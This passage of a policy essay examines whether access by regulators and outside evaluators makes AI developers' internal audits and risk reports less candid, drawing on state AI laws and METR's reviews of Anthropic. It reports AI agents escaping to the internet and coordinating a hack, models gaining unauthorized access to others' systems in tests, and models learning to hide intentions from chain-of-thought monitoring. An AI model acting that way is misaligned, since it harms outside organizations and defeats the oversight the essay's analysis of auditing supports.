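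If the company had trained the engineer to telephone instead of emailing, the expected cost would have stayed at $1 million and the fault would have remained. A training course costs much less than a repair. An email is most likely to prompt a repair when the company doesn't expect it, and a company can usually anticipate an internal audit that happens every year.

Casper advises employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and says AI companies focused on safety should have explicit policies of documenting such discussions. Some readers objected in the comments on *The 6D effect*. One, a train systems engineer, described an email pointing out that drivers could sound a horn more quietly than the rules allowed. The manufacturer made all its new horns louder so that its lawyers would never have to explain the email in court. The engineer thought this saved no lives and annoyed everyone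 who lived near a railway. Written warnings can evidently lead a company to take bad precautions as well as good ones.

Another reader argued that the email adds little, because an engineer who is willing to write it could testify about the conversation later. That may be true if the engineer is brave, remembers the conversation well, and is still available when the trial begins.

Lawmakers could discourage AI developers from staying silent about risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) proposes that developers give authorities their full risk documentation and the public a redacted version, and that courts compare a defendant's documentation with that of its peers. A developer that documented little would then look careless next to its competitors. But the comparison would be useless if every developer had documented little on the same legal advice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans,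 Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many AI labs already disclose too little about their safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims or assign liability.

### Would the audits happen anyway?

Defenders of privilege argue that regulators lose nothing when a company withholds its lawyers' report, because without the privilege the report wouldn't exist. Lawyers can't advise on a technical failure they don't understand, so they need specialists to explain it. Law360's *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Doc Ruling* calls the case for protecting the specialists' work "compelling". A company that suspects its head of research of bypassing a safety rule may well want to investigate in private before deciding what to do.

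This argument is persuasive when something has already gone wrong and a lawsuit is likely, but much less so for routine audits, which companies carry out even though courts seldom protect them. The privilege also gives employees less protection than it seems to, because it belongs to the company. If the AI developer decides to cooperate with a prosecutor, it can hand over what the two engineers told its lawyers, even if the engineers object.

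Defenders can also blame the missing reports on *Capital One* rather than on privilege. If courts reliably protected investigators' reports, lawyers would have less reason to forbid them. The Supreme Court similarly wrote in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". The lawyer who largely gave up written reports after 2020 is evidence for this view.

Schwarcz and colleagues partly accept it. They propose protecting the documents produced in a breach investigation, whether or not a lawyer is involved, and in return requiring companies to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write freely and talk to the people who have to make the repairs. The AI developer's regulator might still not learn that the head of research knew about the gate, unless the law listed that among the facts to disclose.

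A regulator that reads routine audits could also ask a company, if it has the legal power to do so, for a list of the investigations that lawyers ran in the past year, with dates and subjects. Companies normally have to provide a similar list in lawsuits, describing the privileged documents they withhold without revealing the legal advice. If the list of investigations included an inquiry into access to unreleased models, and the internal audit for the same year had no findings about access, the inspector would know to start with access.

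## Whether access by AI regulators would make internal audits less candid

Most AI regulators can't get a company's internal audits, so they can't compare them with a list of investigations by the company's lawyers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on developers of the most powerful AI models, but none appears to require developers to hand over internal audit reports. Developers send summaries of related work instead. The European Union has broader powers.

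### What each law lets regulators read

The three state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework.

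| Law | What regulators receive about internal use of models | Can they demand an internal audit report? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The law gives them no such power | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Not yet, but the state can add reporting duties | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
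| Illinois, SB 315 | Regular summaries and, from 2028, an outside auditor's yearly report | Apparently not, but the outside auditor may ask for it | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Reports on models and serious incidents | Probably, if they need it to judge compliance | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public database of AI laws, developers send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must limit them to staff who need to see them. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, as are the reports that developers file after a "critical safety incident", meaning a death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. SB 53 doesn't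 let the office enter a building or ask for files. But the Attorney General, who alone can seek fines, could sue a developer and then obtain an audit report through discovery.

New York's governor signed the final version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies much of the wording of California's SB 53 but gives officials more freedom. The office that administers it may pass developers' summaries to other agencies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, whereas SB 53 expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and reports from employees. New York's office may also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, which is probably the easiest way for a US regulator to start receiving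 AI developers' audit findings.

New York's law also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports on internal use from public records requests if developers file them under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A judge might well apply the exemption despite the error, and another exemption may cover the reports, but a developer's lawyers would still notice the error when deciding how much to put in a summary.

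Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance and assess their internal controls. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the auditor must describe each departure from the law. The developer has 30 days to send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General and to publish a redacted copy. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, whereas a drug company can often destroy a routine internal audit once it has fixed the faults. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work.

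The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives regulators the strongest powers of the four. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its technical documentation and any further information needed to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can fine providers that refuse or send misleading answers. Officials must keep what they receive confidential.

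The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires less. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that the model reports required by the code must describe how a model has been used, including to develop other models, but that the code doesn't specify what to disclose about internal use. The code also requires signatories to assign someone to assure the board that risk management is working. That person will probably write the kind of report that the Commission could request.

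The United States has had no comparable federal law. President Biden's 2023 executive order would have made developers report the results of safety tests to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argued in July that the three states had essentially created a national framework "even without federal action". Federal evaluators test some models, but only if the developers agree.

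### The skipped release gate under each law

Suppose all four laws apply in full to the invented AI developer, and its auditors have just told the board about the skipped release gate. Real developers have similar gates. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for safety testing before it released its Claude Mythos Preview model widely within the company.

In California, the developer has to summarize "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. That includes the safety team's tests but probably not the audit, because the auditors checked whether people had followed a procedure, not how dangerous the model was. In its next summary, the developer could truthfully report that the team had tested the fifth model and found nothing alarming, without mentioning that 300 engineers had already been using it for 19 days. The developer would also have no incident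 to report, because the model had hurt nobody.

Yet skipping the gate violated the law, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks and the gate was in the framework. The audit report therefore gives the company written proof of a violation that it has no duty to tell the state about.

New York's office would receive much the same summary. An official who found it lacking in detail could contact the person the developer had named as "responsible for receiving inquiries", but the law doesn't say that this person has to provide documents in response. The office could write a regulation requiring developers to report any failure to follow their frameworks. Without such a regulation, it would probably not hear about the gate.

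Illinois would be the state most likely to find out whether access makes internal audits less candid. The outside auditor has to look for departures from the framework, and the quickest way to find one is to read the internal auditors' report. If the internal auditors write plainly that staff skipped the approval gate, the outside auditor will have to explain this to the Attorney General. If they write that documentation of internal approvals "could be more consistent", the outside auditor may not open the access logs. From 2028, the outside auditor, a private firm, may therefore have more influence than any official on how internal auditors write.

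The European Commission could ask for the audit report itself, but would need a reason to think it was worth requesting. The code's model reports might not provide one, because they cover models that a company puts on the European market. The fifth model was still used only by the company's own engineers.

### How AI developers differ from companies that FDA regulates

The FDA can do without reading a drug maker's internal audits partly because its inspectors can read most of the factory's other records. State AI regulators have no right to inspect access logs, committee minutes or test records. If they don't read internal audits either, they depend on whatever the developer puts in a summary. The case for restraint depends on inspectors being able to learn what they need elsewhere, which is much less true for AI than for drugs.

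AI regulators are also very new. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that New York's office got its first full-time employee in September 2026. The state's Attorney General set up a team to enforce the law in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An auditor could reasonably doubt that anyone in the state government will soon read a developer's summaries closely.

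Audit reports can outlast the limits on regulators' access to them. Device makers' auditors wrote bluntly when a federal exemption kept their reports from FDA inspectors, who can now read them. An AI auditor has even less reason to assume that today's limits will hold, because Illinois added its audit requirement less than a year after California passed the first of these laws. A careful auditor in 2026 might already write on the assumption that regulators will be able to read the report in 2030.

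FDA sets the rules for drug factories, whereas AI developers write their own frameworks and the states then hold them to those frameworks. A developer that dislikes its audit findings can therefore lower the standard, for example by replacing "the committee must approve every model before internal use" with "the committee reviews internal use as appropriate". The following year's auditors could then candidly report full compliance. The states require developers to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, so outsiders might notice. A company writing its first framework can be vague from the start, though New York makes this a little harder by requiring a description "in detail".

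Because there are few large AI developers, it is harder to hide which one a report concerns. The FDA could describe a fault at an unnamed tablet factory and few readers would guess which one. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, and both New York and California will publish yearly reports with anonymized information about incidents. If the list has eight companies and only two are known to use unreleased models as coding assistants, readers will have a good chance of guessing which company had an incident involving such an assistant. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) concedes that anonymity may be difficult to preserve when the details of a safety test point to the company that ran it.

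### Why auditors might hold back

State fines alone are too small to make companies much more afraid of recording faults. In the earlier example, recording a fault gained the company $2 million, and there was a 30% chance that the regulator would impose a penalty. With California's maximum fine for one violation, the expected penalty is 0.3 × $1 million = $0.3 million, so the company still gains by recording the fault. But SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court treated each of the 19 days as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $19 million and the expected penalty up to 0.3 × $19 million = $5.7 million.

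For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, however, the maximum European fine of 3% would be $300 million. Even a 1% chance of that fine would cost it $3 million on average, more than the $2 million it gains from recording the fault. Company lawyers tend to think about the maximum, even though the Commission would presumably reserve its largest fines for much worse conduct.

Lawsuits could cost even more. New York and Illinois don't let private parties sue under their AI laws, and only the Attorney General can collect California's fines. But the California and New York laws preserve people's existing legal rights, so customers could still sue for negligence if thieves stole their data with the fifth model's help. The audit report would help them show that the developer had broken a published safety promise. Investors in a listed developer might also sue if it had told them it followed its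 framework when its own auditors had found that it didn't.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act protects audit reports from these plaintiffs. An exemption from public records requests keeps a journalist from getting the state's copy of a summary, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the developer to produce the underlying report.

Unsettled standards may discourage candor more than fines do. When a drug auditor finds a storeroom two degrees too warm, the auditor and anyone who reads the report can compare the temperature with a written limit. AI auditors often have no such limit. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) base their advice to regulators partly on the assumption that many safety practices are still immature and the risks poorly understood. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and becoming more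 specific over time. They acknowledge that principles leave companies less certain about what the law requires.

Regulator access would threaten auditors' opinions about whether a precaution is good enough more than their findings about whether people followed it. Suppose the auditors write that the safety team's tests "probably underestimate what the model can do". This may be true of every developer's tests, but the first company to write it down could end up in court against competitors' experts, who have never admitted anything similar about their own tests. The missing sign-off for the fifth model is fairly safe to record, because nobody can dispute what the framework required. Regulators with little expertise of their own probably most need auditors' opinions about whether precautions are good enough.

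This could be worse at AI developers because internal audit is new there. At the Federal Reserve, newcomers became quieter than veterans once they knew that the public would read their words, and most AI auditors will be newcomers to auditing these risks. Auditors at device makers had decades to get used to writing frankly for management, but an AI audit team that expects regulators to read its work from the first year may never develop the habit. The team may also be small, since the three state laws don't appear to require an internal audit team.

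Regulators would also find it hard to detect a loss of candor. Researchers might compare device makers' reports from before and after regulators gained access, but an AI developer may have no earlier reports to compare.

Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to disclose internal governance publicly could discourage developers from "scrutinising their own internal practices too closely". Kolt and colleagues similarly think that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Neither paper offers evidence that this has happened, but California's wording makes it possible. A developer has to summarize the assessments it makes, so it could report less by making fewer or narrower ones. The framework must explain how the developer assesses risks from internal use, which sets a minimum, but the developer has a say in that minimum because it writes the framework.

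California's rule against false statements gives developers another reason not to audit. It bans materially false or misleading claims about compliance with the framework, unless the developer makes them in good faith and they are reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive who says publicly that the company tests every model before internal use may have a defense if they have never heard of the fifth model. Repeating the claim after receiving the audit report would be much harder to excuse. The company could keep its defense by not auditing the gate, but this is riskier than it looks, because a court might not think it reasonable to vouch for a control that nobody had checked.

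### Why auditors might stay frank

An auditor who leaves something out or describes weak tests as sound risks being found out, and outsiders can check some parts of an AI audit more easily than they can check a factory audit. If a developer has kept a copy of its model, an outside evaluator can repeat the dangerous-capability tests and see whether the safety team's results hold up, whereas a drug inspector can't remake an old batch of tablets under the original conditions.

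Repeating the tests is also difficult. Charnock and colleagues note that some of the most useful tests of how well models can do AI research are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. Evaluators also need access to the model, which the state laws don't guarantee. And no test of the fifth model would show who had used it before the committee approved it, or what the head of research knew. Finding that out would require checking the access logs for the first and asking people about the second.

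Those people can go to the authorities. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation of the law and reports it to the Attorney General. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an internal auditor of safety controls probably qualifies. The two engineers probably don't, because they only used the model to write code, but the law preserves their rights under California's general whistleblower statute.

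SB 53 also helps auditors who are passed over for promotion and can rarely prove why, a problem that other protections leave largely unsolved. Once a covered employee shows that reporting was a contributing factor in the developer's decision, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. When judges decide whether to stop retaliation while a case continues, they must also consider its "chilling effect" on other employees.

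Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, but a director or officer accused in a report doesn't receive that report. If the head of research were an officer, an auditor could therefore accuse them in a report that the board would see and they would not. This could improve candor even if no regulator read the audits.

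These protections are uneven. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR. Illinois gives employees somewhat more help than California does, while New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. More importantly, a whistleblower needs something to report. At least two people know about it when a manager orders an auditor to delete a finding, but nobody except the auditor may ever know about a decision not to ask the engineers another question.

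Penalties for false statements also deter some kinds of concealment. Once its own auditors have found a model that didn't pass its tests before internal use, the developer can't safely tell California that every model does. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead regulators, because their reports create a written record that can be used against them if their claims turn out to be wrong. But a company that fears a written record can also write less, as many lawyers advised their clients to do after cyberattacks. A rule against misleading statements is much less useful when the company can choose a vague statement than when it has to make a specific one.

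Access would probably have little effect on how candidly auditors report findings that other evidence can confirm, such as a missing approval or the result of a test that somebody can repeat. It is more likely to discourage auditors from giving frank opinions about whether precautions are good enough, and staff from speaking to them in confidence. That risk is still limited in the United States, because regulators receive summaries and have no routine right to the reports. It will grow when Illinois's outside auditors start work, and it may already be larger for companies that expect the European Commission to ask for their files.

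### Safe harbors for what developers report

Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. They modeled this safe harbor on ones in environmental and financial regulation and drew on earlier suggestions for AI. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from the protection, though others came from universities and research institutes.

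The proposal is relevant to internal audits because the information developers would report includes auditing procedures and cases in which safeguards "were not effective or were not adopted". The skipped release gate is such a case, so the developer would report it to the government, other developers and independent experts. The law would limit the consequences of that disclosure for the company.

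How much the safe harbor helped would depend on what "arising from" meant. If it covered only the act of reporting, customers couldn't sue the developer for telling the government about the gate, but they could still sue over the stolen data and ask for the audit report. If it covered the underlying conduct, the developer might escape liability for a serious violation by reporting it, and the customers might get nothing. A legislature could choose something in between by barring plaintiffs from using the report but not the access logs. That would resemble the protection for hospitals' safety analyses.

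A state safe harbor would have limited reach. California could decide not to fine a developer that reported the skipped gate, but it couldn't bind the European Commission and might not be able to bind a federal court hearing a claim under federal law. Auditors at a company that operates worldwide would still have to consider how the strictest regulator or court might read their reports.

A safe harbor for the company also wouldn't protect the head of research from dismissal, protect the auditor from the head of research, or make anyone who omitted the finding come forward. Kolt and colleagues suggest separate penalties for companies that misreport negligently or deliberately, with auditors approved by the regulator to help catch them. Combining the safe harbor with these penalties makes more sense than using either alone, because it would reduce the consequences of reporting the gate and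 increase the consequences of hiding it, provided that somebody has a realistic chance of finding out.

Those approved auditors would read internal audit reports, of course, so part of the remedy for misreporting is another outside reader.

### Summaries for the public and details for regulators

Charnock and colleagues propose reducing the risk by having developers publish broad or redacted accounts of how they use models internally, and send the more sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators through secure channels. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly.

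The proposal fits the evidence from Denmark, where reporting of aviation incidents improved after a 2001 law kept the reports secret and protected the people who filed them from penalties. An auditor at the AI developer might be willing to write about the head of research in a report that an official will read, but not in one that a newspaper could quote. Under the proposal, the public version might state that the company had found and corrected a failure to test one model before internal use. The regulator's version would add the dates, the number of engineers involved and that a senior manager had known about the testing rule.

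Some of the proposal's questions would come close to revealing that the gate had been bypassed. Developers would disclose how they review their internal practices, what safety measures they have in place, and roughly how many employees have access to internal models. An official who learned that 300 engineers could use the fifth model might ask when they got access and when testing ended. The four questions the paper would put first are less helpful here. They cover what behavior developers monitor for, how internal models' abilities differ from public models', what safety measures exist, and how much of the work on training new models is reviewed by human experts. A developer could answer all four accurately without revealing that anyone had bypassed a control.

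Charnock and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. Confidential reporting protects a company's reputation with the public, but it can't stop a regulator from deciding that the company's practices are inadequate. And without access to the models and the systems around them, outsiders may be unable to check whether a report is accurate. Charnock and colleagues consider the first risk worth taking because a company benefits from finding its problems early. The company as a whole does benefit, but the manager whose decision was the problem benefits less.

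The proposal also does little to keep the details from plaintiffs, and if those details come from a lawyers' report, sending them to a regulator may waive the privilege. A developer cannot be sure that confidential details will stay with the agency that first received them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange them through an existing platform for financial regulators.

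There is a good case for such sharing. Narayan describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026, most of them running on an unreleased research model, got onto the internet and coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials in other states would have good reason to want to know about such an incident. But each new recipient is another reader for auditors to consider, and they can't easily predict how an agency in a state the company has never dealt with will use what it learns.

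Giving regulators a summary instead of the full audit creates another opportunity to soften the findings, since somebody at the developer has to write the summary. The auditors could write that the head of research knew about the gate, and a lawyer could shorten this to "an approval was not obtained in one instance". The internal report would be candid, but the regulator would still be missing its most important fact. Regulators could discourage this by occasionally asking to see the document behind a summary. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but it doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services a right to read them.

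## What AI developers have shown outside evaluators

California and New York will mostly receive summaries of what AI developers learn about their own risks. Developers have already chosen to let some outside evaluators read much more, including unredacted risk reports and a critique that one developer's staff wrote of their colleagues' work.

An outside evaluator can't fine an AI developer, so the developer has less to fear from showing it an embarrassing document. But a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can decline to invite it back, which gives the evaluator reasons of its own to be less candid.

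### The pilot with four companies

In February 2026 the evaluator METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard they would then be to stop. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process.

Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote one public report covering all four.

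The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish.

METR assessed companies rather than individual models at release, so it could ask about models that only employees used. The invented AI developer's fifth model was one of these. In such a pilot, the developer might truthfully have told METR that 300 engineers used an unreleased model as a coding assistant. METR would have learned about the skipped release gate only if the developer had volunteered that information or handed over records that showed it.

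METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymize any such information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. It did not disclose the redaction of some interesting supporting detail.

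Companies could withdraw without public disclosure, which makes the public report harder to interpret. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and withdrew after reading a damaging private report. If the companies with the worst findings are the most likely to leave, the public report will make the industry look safer than it is, even if METR is candid about the companies that remain. But some of the four might not have joined without this option.

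### What METR left out

METR also wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions. It set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out "an unflattering claim" that it couldn't firmly support and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

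METR would presumably have kept some of the claims it cut if it hadn't needed the companies' cooperation, since it mentions them while explaining how its relationships with companies affected its work. A good editor might have cut the same claims, though. The chilling effect on the evaluator was apparently mild, and readers know about it only because METR told them.

Avoiding comparisons also has a drawback. A board would have a strong reason to act if it learned that its company monitored its models less closely than three competitors did, although the company's executives would then have an equally strong reason not to take part again.

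A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but donors can't give it access to a company's internal models.

### Anthropic's first risk report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks since October 2025, which provides about a year's record of one developer and one evaluator. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with METR's review and an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger.

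This internal review resembles an internal audit report in that employees examined their colleagues' work and wrote down what they thought was wrong with it. But they were judging an argument about whether the models were dangerous, not checking whether staff had followed the rules, so they had no reason to accuse someone like the head of research of breaking them. Telling a colleague that a claim is overconfident is presumably easier than telling the board that the colleague broke a safety rule.

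METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic shared with METR. From 20 August, METR could read a draft of the report, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact. Soon afterwards it received an unredacted draft critique by Anthropic's internal team. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that the company hadn't withheld anything essential.

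Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because penalizing a model for writing about bad intentions may teach it to stop writing about them without removing the intentions.

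Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic tried to hide this. It is still a good argument for having outside readers, because the company corrected its description of itself after somebody asked a follow-up question.

METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen their employer's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published its review, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good because a company would find it hard to coordinate a false story with employees who don't know what it has said. But one interview is too few to show much, and the employees most afraid of their managers probably wouldn't volunteer on a company channel.

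Because of a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's document before publication, but it made no changes. Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions. METR found them justified on balance but recommended summarizing some redacted information about how the models differed, and Anthropic added more detail to the public version.

### Reports that change after a review

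An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The total fell partly because Anthropic had addressed many of the problems, though some issues in the published version were new.

The changes improved Anthropic's report. But a reader who saw only the final versions would learn less about how well the company had assessed itself before an outsider checked.

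METR reviewed the sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 as it stood on 11 February 2026 and again as it stood on 3 March. It recommends reading its review of the February version because that review covers the report "as originally received".

METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI could automate research and development. In its original review, METR found the evidence inadequate to support the conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low, but it agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

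If an evaluator publishes its opinion of the first version it receives, a company has a reason to find its own mistakes and to let its lawyers edit that version before sending it.

### What the public versions left out

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, had an internal version and a public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and kept their conclusions.

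The outside evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

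The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed the risk was low, but the examples affected how long that judgment could hold. Good monitoring may keep a company safe as its models improve, but a company that is safe because its models are weak has to keep checking whether they still are.

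This review is some evidence against the worry that depending on companies makes evaluators timid, because METR criticized a company that could have stopped it from publishing. But it is only one case, and the public might never hear about a review that a company vetoed.

The public and private versions of the August report also describe AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research differently. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI had sped up the research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

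The two versions don't contradict each other, but readers of the public one would probably think the answer was safely below two, while METR learned that it was about two and might be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic wrote the private version for readers who included an outside evaluator, so a confidential outside reader evidently didn't stop it from admitting its uncertainty. It was less forthcoming with the public. This fits the evidence from Danish aviation that publicity discourages candor more than a regulator does. However, the comparison covers only one sentence, and companies tend to simplify their public statements for innocent reasons.

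METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

On the same day, METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The study includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, though they still can't check the conclusion. This is better than the pilot's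 practice of mentioning only the redactions METR thought highly relevant.

### Did the internal critique stay sharp?

The internal review from October 2025 would be a good test of whether outside readers make self-criticism blander, but the published version alone isn't enough to show this. METR saw both the internal team's unredacted draft and the redacted version, so it could tell what Anthropic had removed before publication, but not what the reviewers had chosen not to write. If the reviewers expected METR to read their critique, they may have softened it from the first draft.

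A proper comparison would need at least three kinds of document: critiques the same team wrote before it expected any outside reader, the first draft of a critique it knew METR would see, and the version Anthropic published. Reviewers who didn't know which was which would list the criticisms in each and rate how serious they were.

Anyone comparing a draft review with the published version would also have to find out why criticisms disappeared. Suppose the draft contains 12 serious criticisms and the published review contains 7. If the company had fixed four of the five missing problems, the reviewers left out only one of the eight criticisms that still applied, which would be fairly candid. If the company had fixed none of them, the reviewers left out five criticisms that still applied, and they should be asked to explain why.

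METR could list the faults it finds in a risk report before it reads the internal critique, then count how many of the serious ones the company's reviewers had also found. In 2025 METR received the internal draft soon after the report, so its own list may not have been independent. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also shared non-public material, including an internal review, for the February 2026 review. It would be useful to know whether Anthropic's reviewers had noticed the miscounted survey answer.

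Anthropic could also run an experiment by randomly choosing which sections of the reviewers' critique METR would read, and telling the reviewers before they started work. If they were more critical in the sections METR wouldn't see, the likely cause would be knowing that METR would read the others. With only a few risk reports a year, it might take several years to collect enough sections.

It is hard to predict how outside review will affect internal reviewers. They mostly give opinions about whether evidence is good enough, and AI auditors have good reason to be nervous about putting such opinions in writing. But they are also researchers whose names appear on the review. If they publish a gentle critique and METR finds six significant problems in the same report, they will look careless, so an outside reader doing the same job might make them more rigorous.

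### Evaluators who work inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share reasoned conclusions. It also wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

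Closer access can improve a company's self-assessment before the evaluator has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This resembles the gain in preparation at the Federal Reserve.

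The company still decides how much access evaluators get. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic working on the November study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

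Evaluators who work inside a company may also start to think like its employees, or become employees. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, apart from free use of its models. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they evaluate, but a possible future job there is harder to rule out.

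Other developers are doing something similar, though not always as much as they promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't meet Sam Altman's September commitment to give evaluators the same access as employees. That commitment is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it, just as no company could enforce FDA's policy of not reading internal audits.

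### How much evidence to publish

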